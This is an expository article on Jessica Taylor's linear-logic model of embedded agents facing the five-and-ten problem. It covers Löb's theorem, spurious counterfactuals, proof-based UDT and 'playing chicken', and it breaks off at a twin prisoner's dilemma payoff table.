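# Jessica Taylor's linear-logic model of decisions by embedded agents

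## The five-and-ten problem and the logic used to model it

In 2020 Jessica Taylor published a post called *Modeling naturalized decision problems in linear logic*. It concerns an agent that chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, and whose choice always equals the output of a fixed computer program. Taylor wanted to state exactly in what sense such an agent could have taken the other bill, so she used linear logic, in which a proof uses up its assumptions.

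A decision problem is "naturalized" when it describes the agent and its surroundings as the same kind of thing, physical or computational. Decision theory usually leaves the agent out of the description. It starts with a list of actions and a rule that gives the result of each, and the agent picks from the list.

### Agents inside the world they act on

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain the difference with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he can treat as a function from button presses to pixels. He may not know which game he is playing, but he can hold every candidate in his head and work out what any sequence of presses would do in each. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game.

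Demski and Garrabrant use the term "embedded" for agents like Emmy, who is part of the world she is trying to change. No boundary marks where her output ends and the world's input begins. She is smaller than the world, so she cannot hold a complete model of it. She can reason about herself and modify herself, and she is made of the same stuff as everything around her. Demski and Garrabrant warn against treating these traits as separate, because a world much larger than the agent may also contain copies of it, making it unclear which events count as its output.

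The standard method in decision theory is to maximize f(a), which means checking how good the result f(a) is for each action a and choosing the best action. Alexei has such an f, but Emmy has only a world that contains her, and the action she will take is a fact about that world. She will take only one action, so it is hard to say what she is comparing when she weighs it against the alternatives.

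### Five dollars or ten

The five-and-ten problem reduces this to the smallest possible case. An agent can take a 5 dollar bill or a 10 dollar bill, and it cares only about the money, so it should take the 10. The difficulty is writing down a general method of reasoning that reaches this answer when the agent knows a great deal about itself. A deterministic program that can read its own source code may be able to work out which bill it will take, and then the assumption that it takes the other bill contradicts something it knows.

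Probability theory breaks down here at once. A common way to evaluate an action A is to ask how probable each result B is on the condition that the agent does A:

P(B | A) = P(B and A) / P(A)

If the agent is certain that it will take the $10, it assigns probability zero to taking the $5. It also assigns probability zero to taking the $5 and ending up with $5, so the formula for conditional probability gives 0/0, and the agent has no estimate of what it would get by taking the $5.

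An agent can still choose wrongly when P(A) is above zero and the division is defined. No real agent can rule out a hardware failure, so P(A) may be tiny rather than zero. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an agent that almost always takes the worse action and takes the better one only if cosmic rays have hit its circuits. If it takes the better action, then, it is damaged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent takes the 10 only when damaged and that damage costs it 50 dollars. It then expects 10 − 50 = −40 dollars from taking the 10 and 5 dollars from taking the 5, so it keeps taking the 5. This choice is wrong because the calculation treats the damage as a result of taking the 10, when the damage is what would have had to happen for the agent to take it.

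Forcing the agent to try each action occasionally, at times it cannot predict, works better because the agent then learns from experience what the 10 dollar bill is worth. But Demski and Garrabrant object that an unpredictable action can have different effects from the same action done routinely. In their example, a person applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer is a good judge of character. The interviewer might not detect a one-off random theft but would detect a habit of stealing.

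### How a search for proofs ends with the smaller bill

Agents that reason by strict proof might seem safer, since they have no probabilities to divide by. They fail in a stranger way. Demski and Garrabrant give two short programs, A for the agent and U for the universe, each of which can refer to the other's source code. In outline:

```
A():  for a long time, look for proofs of
          (A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)
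      with x and y each chosen from 0, 5, 10
      if a proof turns up in which x > y, return 5
      otherwise return 10

U():  if A() = 10, return 10
      if A() = 5, return 5
```

The universe pays out whatever the agent picks. The arrow is ordinary mathematical implication, which is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. An implication with a false first part is therefore true regardless of its second part.

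Let P be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0". If the search runs long enough, the agent finds a proof of P, even though the second half of P looks plainly mistaken. One would instead expect the agent to find no proof that favours the 5, reach the last line and take the 10.

The reason is Löb's theorem, which dates from 1955. It applies to any formal theory strong enough to do arithmetic and to talk about its own proofs. For any sentence P, if the theory can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P itself. With □X for "X is provable", this is

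□(□P → P) → □P

By Löb's theorem, a theory can prove "if S is provable in this theory, then S is true" only for sentences S that it already proves.

1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. The agent searches long enough to come across a proof of P.
3. In P, x is 5 and y is 0. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent returns 5.
4. The universe then returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
5. The agent has not returned 10. The second half of P therefore has a false condition, and so it is true as well.
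6. Hence, if P is provable, P is true. Steps 1 to 5 rest only on the source code of the two programs, so the agent's theory can carry them out and prove □P → P.
7. By Löb's theorem, the theory proves P.
8. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5 dollars.

Every step is valid, and P is true. The agent turns down the 10 dollars because it has proved that taking them would yield nothing, and it can prove this only because it turns them down. More thinking does not help, since rechecking the proof would reveal no error, and neither does experience, since the agent never takes the 10 dollars and so never sees what it would have got.

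Step 2 is questionable because a proof can exist without this particular agent finding it. If the agent has a finite time limit, the argument needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) examines the gap between a proof existing and the agent finding it, for an agent that treats its actions more evenly. Updateless decision theory (UDT) judges an action by what follows if the agent's algorithm outputs it, and its proof-based versions look for consequences they can prove. Benson-Tilsen's agent looks for one implication of the form "if I do this, I get that much" for each action, then takes the action with the largest number. To show that this agent takes the 5, the argument needs the further premise that the agent knows its search would reach a proof of "if I take the 10, I get 0" before any proof that attaches a different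 sum to the 10. Without some such premise, the same reasoning would show equally well that it takes the 10, and the theory would contradict itself. The failure therefore depends on the agent's knowledge of its own search. Vladimir Nesov's repair undermines that knowledge by making the agent immediately take any action it has proved it will not take.

Demski and Garrabrant admit to a slight cheat of the same sort in their own example. Their program takes the 5 if it finds a proof and the 10 by default, and nothing else breaks the symmetry. An agent that searched for proofs about both bills, shortest first, and acted on the first one it found would get the 10, but only because the honest proof happens to be very short. If U were replaced by a program that gave the same results in a long, roundabout way, the honest proof would grow, while the misleading one, which doesn't depend on how U works,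 would stay about as short as before.

In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Vladimir Slepnev, writing as cousin_it (2012), credits the discovery to Benja Fallenstein. Slepnev's own example is an agent that receives a proof from outside, checks it, and acts on it if it is valid. A malicious supplier can give the agent a proof that the bad action is best, and the check won't protect the agent because the proof is valid.

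### Logical and spurious counterfactuals

When the agent considers the bill it will not take, it needs a *logical counterfactual*, which supposes that a fixed computation gave an output that it does not in fact give. This is more demanding than an ordinary "what if". Rain on a day that was actually dry is possible to imagine without contradiction, but if a program returns 5 on a given input, supposing that it returned 10 on that input contradicts arithmetic.

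People do seem able to reason about such things. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein give the example of P = NP, the hypothesis that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. It makes sense to say that internet encryption would collapse if P = NP, even to someone with a proof that P ≠ NP. Formal logic cannot single out this consequence, because every consequence follows equally from a falsehood. Soares and Fallenstein wrote in their 2014 paper that they knew of no satisfactory formal account of logical counterfactuals, and Taylor thinks they cannot be formalized.

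The conditional the agent found, "If I take the 10, I get 0", is a *spurious counterfactual*, a conditional about an action that is provable only because the agent can prove that it will not take that action. It looks like a statement about consequences, but it carries no information about the value of U when the agent takes the 10.

Spurious counterfactuals can arise without Löb's theorem. Soares and Fallenstein use proof-based UDT to evaluate what the best output would be for a program that always outputs Low, where High, Med and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1. The method starts with the best outcome and works down, looking for an action that provably leads to each one. The program provably does not output Med, so "if it outputs Med, the outcome is 3" is also provable. If the method happens to try Med before High, it recommends Med. The same method avoids this error when applied to its own source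 code, because it starts with the best outcome. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent's action is not fixed beforehand, and Löb's theorem makes the spurious conditional self-fulfilling, since the conditional helps bring about the fact that makes it true.

### A logic in which assumptions run out

Every argument so far has used ordinary logic, in which a truth can be used any number of times. The French logician Jean-Yves Girard (1987) dropped this feature in linear logic, which he introduced in the journal *Theoretical Computer Science*. In *A taste of linear logic*, Philip Wadler (1993) writes, "If traditional logic is about truth, then linear logic is about food." Girard removed two rules of ordinary logic, one that lets a reasoner copy an assumption and one that lets a reasoner discard it, so a proof must use each assumption exactly once.

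Taylor's model needs only four symbols.

The *linear implication* A ⊸ B means that one can exchange A for B. Given A and A ⊸ B, one can conclude B, which uses up both A and the implication. In ordinary logic one could conclude "A and B", since A would still be available. In Wadler's example, A is having a cake and B is being full, so the exchange leaves one full and without a cake. To prove A ⊸ B, one assumes a single A and derives B, using that A once. Taylor writes the linear implication as a plain arrow in her post.

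The *tensor* A ⊗ B means having both A and B at once. To derive it, one divides the available resources into two separate piles and derives A from one and B from the other. In another of Wadler's examples, ten zlotys buy a pizza and ten zlotys buy a cake, so pizza ⊗ cake costs twenty. Someone who already has A ⊗ B may split it into A and B but must then use both. So A does not yield A ⊗ A, nor does A ⊗ A yield A.

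The mark *!* makes a proposition reusable. Whoever has !A may copy it, discard it, or turn it into a plain A. Lincoln (1992), in *Linear Logic*, compares !A to a printing press for A's and gives the example that the US government has !Dollars while citizens do not. A derivation of A gives !A only if everything used in it was itself reusable. For example, an endless supply of banknotes buys an endless supply of pizza, but a single note does not. Adding *!* recovers all of ordinary logic as a special case. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Linear Logic* (2006) explains, the usual "A implies B" becomes !A ⊸ B, an exchange that may use as many A's as it needs. Taylor calls reusable propositions "classical".

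The last symbol is *zero*, written 0, a proposition unrelated to the sum of 0 dollars in the previous example. It is the contradiction of linear logic. From any collection of resources that includes 0, one can derive anything, and the rest of the collection is used up. For example (this one is not Taylor's), suppose a shop issued a coupon with the rule Coupon ⊸ 0. The holder could exchange it for anything, including a house. The rule is harmless if nobody has a coupon, and in practice it means that no coupon can ever turn up. Similarly, A ⊗ B ⊸ 0 states that A and B never hold together.

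### The vending machine

Taylor's introductory example is a machine that sells two things for a dollar each:

Dollar ⊸ CandyBar  
Dollar ⊸ Gumball

A customer with one dollar can derive CandyBar or Gumball, but not CandyBar ⊗ Gumball, because deriving the tensor requires splitting the customer's resources into two piles, and one dollar can't be in both. With two dollars, the customer can derive it. Lincoln uses the same example with two brands of cigarettes. In ordinary logic, "a dollar implies Marlboros" and "a dollar implies Camels" together entail that a dollar implies Marlboros and Camels. That inference is valid, but it doesn't describe what a dollar buys in a shop.

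The machine's two offers must be reusable, unlike the dollar, and this matters for everything Taylor builds later. Each offer therefore has an unwritten ! in front of it. Without the !, a customer who bought the candy bar would still have an unused offer of a gumball, and linear logic doesn't allow a proof to leave such an offer unused. Linear logic also has a connective, &, for a choice between two things, but Taylor's model doesn't use it and instead gives each option its own rule.

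Taylor was drawn to this logic by irreversibility. Once the dollar is in the machine, it can't be spent on the other purchase. Girard had similarly observed in a later survey, *Linear Logic* (1995), that implication in real life is causal, and that a causal step cannot be repeated because taking it changes the conditions that allowed it. Choosing a bill is such a step, since an agent that takes the 10 can no longer take the 5. Ordinary logic needs an extra assumption to rule out taking both, but in linear logic this follows from the rule that the same starting position cannot be used twice.

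If a program returns "Ten", that is a mathematical fact and can be used any number of times. A model of an agent with source code therefore needs both reusable propositions about what the program returns and propositions about opportunities that are gone once the agent has acted.

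## The choice between two bills, without and with a program behind it

Taylor begins with the choice alone and leaves the agent's program out. The model has four atoms, which are propositions with no internal structure. Start is the state of facing the two bills, End is the state of being done, and $5 and $10 mean having one bill or the other. Two rules connect them:

```
TakeFive :  Start ⊸ End ⊗ $5
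TakeTen  :  Start ⊸ End ⊗ $10
```

Each rule's name comes before its colon. Both rules are reusable, like the vending machine's offers, but the agent has only one Start. It aims to prove Start ⊸ End ⊗ $X for the highest X it can.

TakeTen is already a proof for X = 10. Taylor stops there, but writing the proof out in full shows what happens to the other rule. Below, "A, B ⊢ C" means that one can derive C by using up A and B, and !TakeTen is the reusable form of the rule Start ⊸ End ⊗ $10. Each step applies one of the inference rules listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

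1. `Start ⊢ Start`, because anything yields itself.
2. `End ⊗ $10 ⊢ End ⊗ $10`, for the same reason.
3. `Start, (Start ⊸ End ⊗ $10) ⊢ End ⊗ $10`. The agent hands over Start and receives End ⊗ $10, which uses up the implication too.
4. `Start, !TakeTen ⊢ End ⊗ $10`, because a reusable rule can do the work of a single-use one.
5. `Start, !TakeTen, !TakeFive ⊢ End ⊗ $10`, because a reusable rule may also go unused.
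6. `!TakeTen, !TakeFive ⊢ Start ⊸ End ⊗ $10`, which is the goal.

TakeFive appears only at step 5, as an available rule that the proof does not use. Swapping the two rules gives an equally short proof of Start ⊸ End ⊗ $5.

### One Start buys one bill

Ordinary logic would give the agent both bills, for the same reason that it lets one dollar buy both brands of cigarettes. Start is still true after it has implied End and $5, so End and $10 follow as well. The agent then has 15 dollars and is also still at Start. Taylor doesn't work through this comparison with ordinary logic.

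Adding an axiom that nobody ever has both bills makes the problem worse. Start implies both bills, so Start would be false and the agent could never face the choice. A classical model has to change the rules instead, for instance to "if the agent is at Start and takes the 10, it gets 10 dollars". But the agent takes only one bill, so one of the two rules has a false condition, and implications with false conditions misled the proof-searching agent into taking the 5.

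In linear logic, the agent can't have both bills, because the number of Starts plus the number of bills stays constant. The agent begins with one Start and no bills, so the total is 1. Each rule removes one Start and adds one bill, which leaves the total at 1. Having both bills would require a total of at least 2.

This argument, which is also not in Taylor's post, assumes that a proof can only apply the exchanges one after another. Lincoln describes a result that supports this assumption. It concerns Petri nets, which are diagrams of places holding tokens, with transitions that remove tokens from some places and add them to others. If each transition is written as a reusable linear implication, a conclusion is provable exactly when some sequence of transitions turns the starting tokens into the final ones. Taylor's two rules are transitions of this kind. They turn one Start into either End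 and $5 or End and $10, and then neither rule can be applied again. Taylor says that no proof can yield more than $10 as long as the logic is consistent. The Petri net result proves this for the simple case, since there are only two outcomes to check.

The logic doesn't rank those two outcomes. $5 and $10 are just names, and the derivations would work the same way if they were "apple" and "pear". The preference for the larger bill comes from the instruction to look for the highest X, which the agent applies outside the logic when it compares the things it can prove. Lincoln writes a price of five dollars as five copies of a Dollar proposition joined by ⊗. In that notation, $10 would contain more copies than $5, but the logic still wouldn't rank a proof ending in ten copies above one ending in five.

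### Carrying out a proof

Taylor treats a proof of Start ⊸ End ⊗ $10 as a way to get 10 dollars. This relies on the Curry-Howard correspondence, which matches propositions with types of data and proofs with programs. For example, a proof of "A implies A" corresponds to the program that takes an input of type A and returns it unchanged. A proof of A ⊸ B corresponds to a program that consumes one A and produces one B. So the agent takes the 10 dollar bill by running TakeTen, a procedure that consumes the opportunity to choose and returns a finished problem and the bill.

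The agent can write out both proofs and compare where they end, because only carrying out a proof uses up the real Start.

A robot can follow such a proof literally. *Proof-Carrying Plans* (Hill, Komendantskaya and Petrick, 2020) presents a logic for checking plans that borrows from linear logic and other logics of resources. In its running example, a robot hand has to stack one of two blocks on the other. The blocks start on a table, and the plan is to pick up block *a* and put it down on block *b*. In the logic, this plan is a function whose type is the change from the first arrangement of blocks to the second. Proving that the function has that type proves that the plan works. Hill and colleagues did this in Agda, a language in which a computer checks proofs, and they can extract a program from the result to run on a robot.

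### The two rules as one menu

One can replace TakeFive and TakeTen with a single rule. This remark is not Taylor's. It uses the connective &, pronounced "with". Someone who has A & B may take A or B, but not both, and Lincoln glosses it as "one's own choice". The single rule is

```
Take :  Start ⊸ (End ⊗ $5) & (End ⊗ $10)
```

Proving the equivalence takes two steps. First, having two reusable propositions !A and !B is the same as having !(A & B), a reusable choice between them, because one can make the choice repeatedly and take either side each time. So the two rules amount to one reusable choice of rule. Second, choosing between "Start for the 5" and "Start for the 10" is the same as exchanging Start for a choice between the 5 and the 10. To prove A & B, one derives A from all the available resources and derives B from the same resources, since whoever receives A & B will take only one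 side.

The single rule also works without its !, since the agent has one Start and so uses the rule once. The separate rules each needed a ! so that the agent could discard the one it didn't use, but with the single rule, the option the agent doesn't choose leaves nothing to discard.

End has to stay inside both brackets. If the rule gave End ⊗ ($5 & $10) instead, the agent would reach the end of the problem with its choice still open.

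Linear logic has another connective, ⊕, for a choice that someone else makes. Bosser, Cavazza and Champagnat (2010), in *Linear Logic for Non-Linear Storytelling*, use it to model turning points in *Madame Bovary*, such as whether Emma goes to her former lover for help. A proof then has to cover every way the story might go. If Taylor's agent had Start ⊸ (End ⊗ $5) ⊕ (End ⊗ $10), it could prove that it would get one of the bills, but not that it would get the $10 bill.

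### Plans as proofs before Taylor

Researchers had used linear logic for planning for about thirty years before Taylor's post. Masseron, Tollu and Vauzeilles (1993), in *Generating Plans in Linear Logic*, proved a theorem that matches proofs with sequences of actions, using only Girard's logic. Masseron and colleagues had circulated the work since 1990. They thought earlier attempts to describe plans in logic had fallen short for lack of a suitable logic.

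Much of the trouble had come from the frame problem, the problem of stating what an action leaves unchanged. Moving a block doesn't change the wall's color, but a classical description needs an axiom to establish that. *Equational Logic Programming, Actions, and Change* (Große, Hölldobler and colleagues, 1992) explains that early classical accounts needed one such axiom for each pairing of an action with a property, so 10 actions and 20 properties required 200 axioms. Linear logic needs none, because an action uses up only what its rule mentions and leaves the rest unchanged.

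Große and colleagues illustrate the method with a thirsty man named Bert, who has a dollar note and a quarter. Lemonade costs 75 cents, and the machine takes only quarters, but a cashier will change a dollar into four of them. The two actions are

```
Dollar                        ⊢  Quarter ⊗ Quarter ⊗ Quarter ⊗ Quarter
Quarter, Quarter, Quarter     ⊢  Lemonade
```

The proof starts from Dollar and Quarter and ends in Lemonade ⊗ Quarter ⊗ Quarter. It uses the first rule and then the second, so the plan is to get change and then buy the lemonade. Bert cannot prove that he ends up with just the lemonade, because the logic has no way to drop the two leftover quarters.

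Chrpa, Surynek and Vyskočil (2009), in *Encoding of Planning Problems and Their Optimizations in Linear Logic*, come closer to Taylor's notation. They write each action as a reusable linear implication. A plan exists if and only if the goal is provable from the initial state and the actions, and the uses of these implications in the proof give the plan. Taylor's first case is then a planning problem with a one-action solution. Earlier, Dixon, Smaill and Bundy (2006), in *Planning as Deductive Synthesis in Intuitionistic Linear Logic*, used a proof assistant to build plans while building proofs.

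The first case would not be new to a planning researcher, and Taylor calls it "utterly trivial". Bert's plan involves dollars, quarters and a machine, but the description leaves out the process in his head that selects the plan. In this respect he is like Alexei playing his video game. Taylor's contribution is to connect the choice to a fact about the agent itself. *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* questioned the value of her model. In her reply, Taylor explained that she wanted a well-defined mathematical framework in which there are, in some sense, choices, and in which the agent believes that these choices match the results of a particular Turing machine. She connected this to the puzzle of free will and determinism, since the framework has some properties of each.

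### Adding the program

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer program. Let M be one, and let Ret(M, x) be the proposition that M halts and returns x. To express that the agent's action always equals M's output, Taylor makes each action produce something extra and adds two rules:

```
TakeFive    :  Start ⊸ End ⊗ $5 ⊗ !ITookFive
TakeTen     :  Start ⊸ End ⊗ $10 ⊗ !ITookTen
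MachineFive :  !ITookFive ⊸ !Ret(M, "Five")
MachineTen  :  !ITookTen ⊸ !Ret(M, "Ten")
```

ITookFive and ITookTen are tokens that assure the agent of what it has done. The two Machine rules turn a token into a fact about M. Together they encode the assumption "my source code is M", but only in one direction, from the action to the output. No rule leads from a fact about M to an action. (Taylor leaves out the ! marks and instead states in words that the tokens are classical.)

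Suppose the agent takes the 10. Written out in full, the derivation goes as follows.

1. The agent has Start.
2. TakeTen uses up Start and gives End ⊗ $10 ⊗ !ITookTen.
3. The agent splits this into End, $10 and !ITookTen.
4. It copies the token, which the ! permits.
5. MachineTen exchanges one copy for !Ret(M, "Ten").
6. The agent now has End ⊗ $10 ⊗ !ITookTen ⊗ !Ret(M, "Ten").

The agent has the bill, a lasting record of what it did, and the knowledge that M returns "Ten". It learned this mathematical fact by acting, without running M.

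The tokens are reusable because the agent's goal is still to prove Start ⊸ End ⊗ $X, with nothing left over. If ITookTen were a single-use resource, the agent would be stuck with it, as Bert is with his two quarters, and could not prove the goal it proved easily in the first case. The ! lets the agent discard both the fact about M and the token. Chrpa and colleagues handle leftovers differently, by adding to the goal a symbol that absorbs whatever remains.

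Reusable tokens also fit what the tokens mean, because the fact that the agent took the 10 stays true no matter how often it is used. An agent may need to use the fact that M returns "Ten" more than once if its payoff also depends on what other programs return, as when the agent has a twin.

Chrpa and colleagues likewise put a ! on facts that no action changes, but their encoding includes these facts in the initial state, so the planner can use them from the start. In Taylor's model, Ret(M, "Ten") may have been true all along, but the agent cannot use it until it has acted.

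The program makes the difference between the two logics much larger. Without it, ordinary logic only gave the agent too much money. With it, ordinary logic derives both tokens from the same Start, and therefore both Ret(M, "Five") and Ret(M, "Ten"). This is a contradiction because M returns only one answer. Start is therefore impossible again, this time without any added axiom about the bills. Linear logic avoids the contradiction because a single Start yields only one token.

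For the same reason, the model covers only a single choice. With two Starts and the same M, an agent could take the 5 the first time and the 10 the second, and would then have proved that M returns both answers. To model a repeated choice, which Taylor doesn't attempt here, one could give M the round number as an input. M could then return "Five" in round 1 and "Ten" in round 2 without contradiction.

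### Why the agent cannot look up its answer first

The order of the rules keeps the agent from learning M's output before it chooses. To derive Ret(M, "Ten"), the agent needs ITookTen, which only TakeTen produces. TakeTen uses up Start, so the agent has no choice left to make by the time it knows what M returns.

Taylor regards it as essential that the agent not know beforehand what M returns. If the agent knew that M returns "Ten", it could still take the 5. MachineFive would then give Ret(M, "Five"), which would contradict what the agent already knew.

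But M is a program, so one could also find out what it returns by running it instead of using the four rules. Taylor answers that reasoning about M becomes harder the longer M runs, and that M runs until the agent decides.

Suppose M is programmed to determine what it will return by simulating its own run, step by step, to the end before answering. If M finishes in T steps, the simulation takes at least T steps and answering takes at least one more, so T must be at least T + 1. No finite number satisfies this, so M never finishes and the agent never acts.

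The calculation covers only step-by-step simulation. A proof about a program can be far shorter than the program's run, and the agent that reasoned itself into taking the 5 dollars used such a proof. Taylor's four rules prevent this because they provide no way to prove things about M directly. If the agent could also do arithmetic, it could reason about M's code, and something else would have to prevent it from reaching the answer early. The growing difficulty that Taylor mentions makes an early answer harder to reach in practice, but not logically impossible.

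### Time limits and programs that never halt

Taylor notes that the construction fails if M must return an answer within a fixed number of steps. Suppose the limit is 1,000 steps. Nothing in the model measures time, and Start doesn't expire while the agent thinks, so the agent can run M for 1,000 steps, see "Ten", and still have its Start. It then knows M's output and is free to take the 5, which the rules were supposed to prevent. Without a limit, the agent can't count on having the answer after any particular number of steps.

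This restricts the model to agents that can deliberate indefinitely. Strictly speaking, it excludes any real computer that has to answer by a deadline, unless whoever is reasoning about the choice has the same deadline and cannot finish running M in time.

A program with no time limit may never halt, and the model needs no extra rule for that case. If M never halts, Ret(M, x) is false for every x. An agent that matches M never uses TakeFive or TakeTen, so it never has a token, and neither Machine rule can apply. The agent keeps its Start forever and derives nothing about M's output. Conversely, if the agent never acts, M cannot return anything, because returning "Ten" would mean the agent eventually takes the 10.

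A proof of Start ⊸ End ⊗ $X is finite, and carrying it out leaves the agent with a bill, so an agent that deliberates forever corresponds to no proof of the goal. If M never halts and the agent takes a bill anyway, the agent gets a false statement about M from MachineFive or MachineTen. The mistake is the assumption that M was its source code.

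## An agent assured of its own action, and an agent with a twin

In an appendix to her post, Taylor considers an agent that learns M's output while it still has its Start. Suppose the agent holds !Ret(M, "Five"), the reusable fact that M returns "Five". Her four rules can't produce this fact before the agent acts, so it must come from elsewhere, such as a proof about M's code.

Taylor takes for granted that M cannot return two different answers. As a rule, which she does not write out, this is

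```
OneAnswer :  !Ret(M, "Five") ⊗ !Ret(M, "Ten") ⊸ 0
```

The agent can then reason as follows.

1. It has Start and !Ret(M, "Five").
2. TakeTen exchanges Start for End ⊗ $10 ⊗ !ITookTen.
3. MachineTen exchanges the token for !Ret(M, "Ten").
4. OneAnswer exchanges the two facts about M for 0.
5. From 0, the agent derives End ⊗ $1,000,000. The End and the $10 from step 2 vanish, because 0 uses up whatever accompanies it.

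The agent has proved Start ⊸ End ⊗ $1,000,000, using a proof in which it takes the 10. This is a spurious counterfactual, since there is no $1,000,000 to win. Taking the 5 leads to no contradiction, because it only yields Ret(M, "Five") again.

### Defying the assurance or fulfilling it

Taylor's agent maximizes guaranteed utility, meaning that it carries out the proof with the highest payoff it can find. A million is more than 5, so it takes the 10. If M is the agent's source code, then M has returned "Ten" and the assurance was false. Taylor concludes that nobody can correctly assure this agent that it will take the 5.

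A more timid agent might judge each bill by the worst outcome it can prove. From Zero it can derive a debt of a million dollars as easily as a gain, so taking the 10 looks terrible, while taking the 5 yields 5 dollars at worst. The timid agent therefore takes the 5 and M returns "Five", so the assurance is true because the agent acted on it. If the agent's theory can prove that this would happen, then by Löb's theorem the agent can prove the assurance without an informant, as the agent that searched for proofs did.

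Both agents use the same rules and the same logic, and only their policies for choosing among proofs differ.

Taylor doesn't discuss the opposite assurance, !Ret(M, "Ten"), but the same derivation works with the bills swapped. Taking the 5 now leads to 0 and the imaginary million, so the maximizing agent takes the 5. Nobody can correctly assure it that it will take the 10 either, and believing this false assurance costs it 5 dollars.

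One might instead drop the principle that anything follows from a contradiction. *minimal intuitionistic logic as a setting for logical counterfactuals* explores a logic without it. Taylor does not suggest this change, but it would help in her model because the agent could no longer derive the million, while TakeTen would still give it 10 dollars and TakeFive 5. The agent would take the 10 whatever anyone told it, and it could know in advance that it would.

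### Limited time

The appendix depends on resources running out only in that the agent can take just one bill. This limit ties the contradiction to one action, whereas in ordinary logic Start alone already leads to a contradiction. But linear logic doesn't block the spurious conditional once the agent has the assurance.

It also doesn't prevent the agent from getting the assurance. Suppose M halts after a million steps and returns "Ten". A written record of those steps is a proof that M returns "Ten", so any theory that can describe computations contains such a proof. Combining the proof with TakeFive and MachineFive yields 0, from which any sum of money follows. With unlimited deduction, the agent could therefore prove that taking the 5 makes it rich.

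The agent doesn't find this proof because it acts first. If it had found the proof before acting, it would have taken the 5, and M would not have returned "Ten". Its limited time and its policy of taking the highest payoff it can prove keep it from doing so. The instruction to prove Start ⊸ End ⊗ $X for the highest X therefore makes sense only if it is limited to proofs the agent can find before it acts.

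Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, points out that in a computable universe, any reasonable formal system can prove "silly" conditionals about actions the agent does not take. Slepnev's remedy is to give the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that immediately tells it whether a statement has a proof. Because the agent's program consults the oracle, the formal system cannot determine the agent's action by following the program's steps. Taylor's M is an ordinary program, so its output is provable if it halts.

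*Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* gives Taylor little credit for dealing with spurious counterfactuals. It argues that they arise only when a theory uses the "if" of logic in place of the "if" of counterfactuals, so almost any other formalism would avoid them. Taylor replied that she had not aimed to solve them, and had added the appendix because she expected readers close to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had worked on the problem, to ask about it. Her derivation also counts against the post's premise, because linear implication differs from ordinary implication and still allows a spurious conditional.

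### Which outcome the agent looks for first

Taylor describes her solution as essentially the one in Benson-Tilsen's *UDT with Known Search Order*. For each action, the agent in that paper uses a halting oracle to check possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one that provably follows from the action. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff.

Benson-Tilsen shows that the recorded payoff is always either the true one or the one at the top of the list. The true conditional is provable by assumption. If a false one is also provable, the theory proves that the agent won't take the action, because an action cannot have two payoffs. Every conditional about that action is then provable, including the one for the payoff at the top of the list, which the agent checks first.

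The agent's choice therefore depends only on the true payoffs and the first entry in each list. Suppose the list for the 5 starts with 5 and the list for the 10 starts with 0.

1. Assume the theory proves that the agent won't take the 10.
2. Every conditional about the 10 is then provable, so the agent records 0 for it.
3. The agent records 5 for the 5, which is both the first entry and the true payoff.
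4. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the 5 and does not take the 10.
5. So if the theory proves that the agent won't take the 10, the agent won't take it. The theory can prove this too, and Löb's theorem then removes the "if".

The agent takes the 5. If the list for the 10 had started with 7, the agent would have recorded 7 in step 2 and taken the 10, so the argument would have failed. But starting that list with 7 doesn't always work. If the smaller bill were worth 8 dollars and its list started with 8, the agent would take the 8 instead of the 10.

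If infinity is at the top of both lists, a proof that the agent would not take the 10 would make it record infinity for the 10. It would then take the 10, unless it had also recorded infinity for the 5. In that case, the theory would have proved that the agent takes neither bill, but the agent would still take one. Either way, the theory would have proved something false. So if the theory proves only truths, the agent records 5 for the 5 and 10 for the 10, and takes the 10. Benson-Tilsen proves that only this search order guarantees the best action whatever the payoffs are. If there is a highest possible payoff, it can replace infinity.

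### Playing chicken

Nesov's repair, called "playing chicken with the universe", makes the agent immediately take any action it has proved it won't take. Slepnev's oracle agent starts with this check. A spurious proof about an action would imply a proof that the agent won't take it, but the agent would then take it, making that conclusion false. A theory that proves only truths therefore proves no spurious conditionals about the agent's actions.

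Putting infinity first has the same effect, as does the approach in Taylor's appendix. When an assurance rules out an action, that action leads to 0, and from 0 the agent can derive an arbitrarily large payoff. Her agent therefore plays chicken by pursuing the highest payoff, without needing a special instruction.

Benson-Tilsen finds playing chicken unsatisfying because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. An agent that could rewrite its code might also delete the check. The method is harder to use with probabilities because, in one framework, taking any action that has probability zero might only raise its probability to an infinitesimal. Taylor's agent has no separate check to delete, but it gives up the same self-knowledge, since it cannot correctly know its choice in advance, even when that choice is the right one.

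A later post by the same author superseded the report in November 2014. The post considers agents that always reach a decision and learn about the universe only by asking an oracle which payoffs provably follow from which actions. If such an agent does not play chicken with some action, one can use Löb's theorem to show that the agent won't take that action, whatever its payoff. The agent would therefore miss even an enormous payoff. So any agent of this type that does best in every simple universe must play chicken with each action.

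The later result assumes that the payoff of each action is provable. This assumption can fail when another agent is involved. If the other agent also consults an oracle, the first agent may be unable to prove what the other will do.

### The agent and its twin

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get more if both cooperate than if both defect. In the twin version, the two players run the same program.

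Taylor's linear-logic post mentions this problem only as a reason to make facts about programs available to the agent. In an earlier post, she sets the agent's payoff at 10 if its twin cooperates, plus 1 if the agent itself defects.

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 10 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 11 | 1 |

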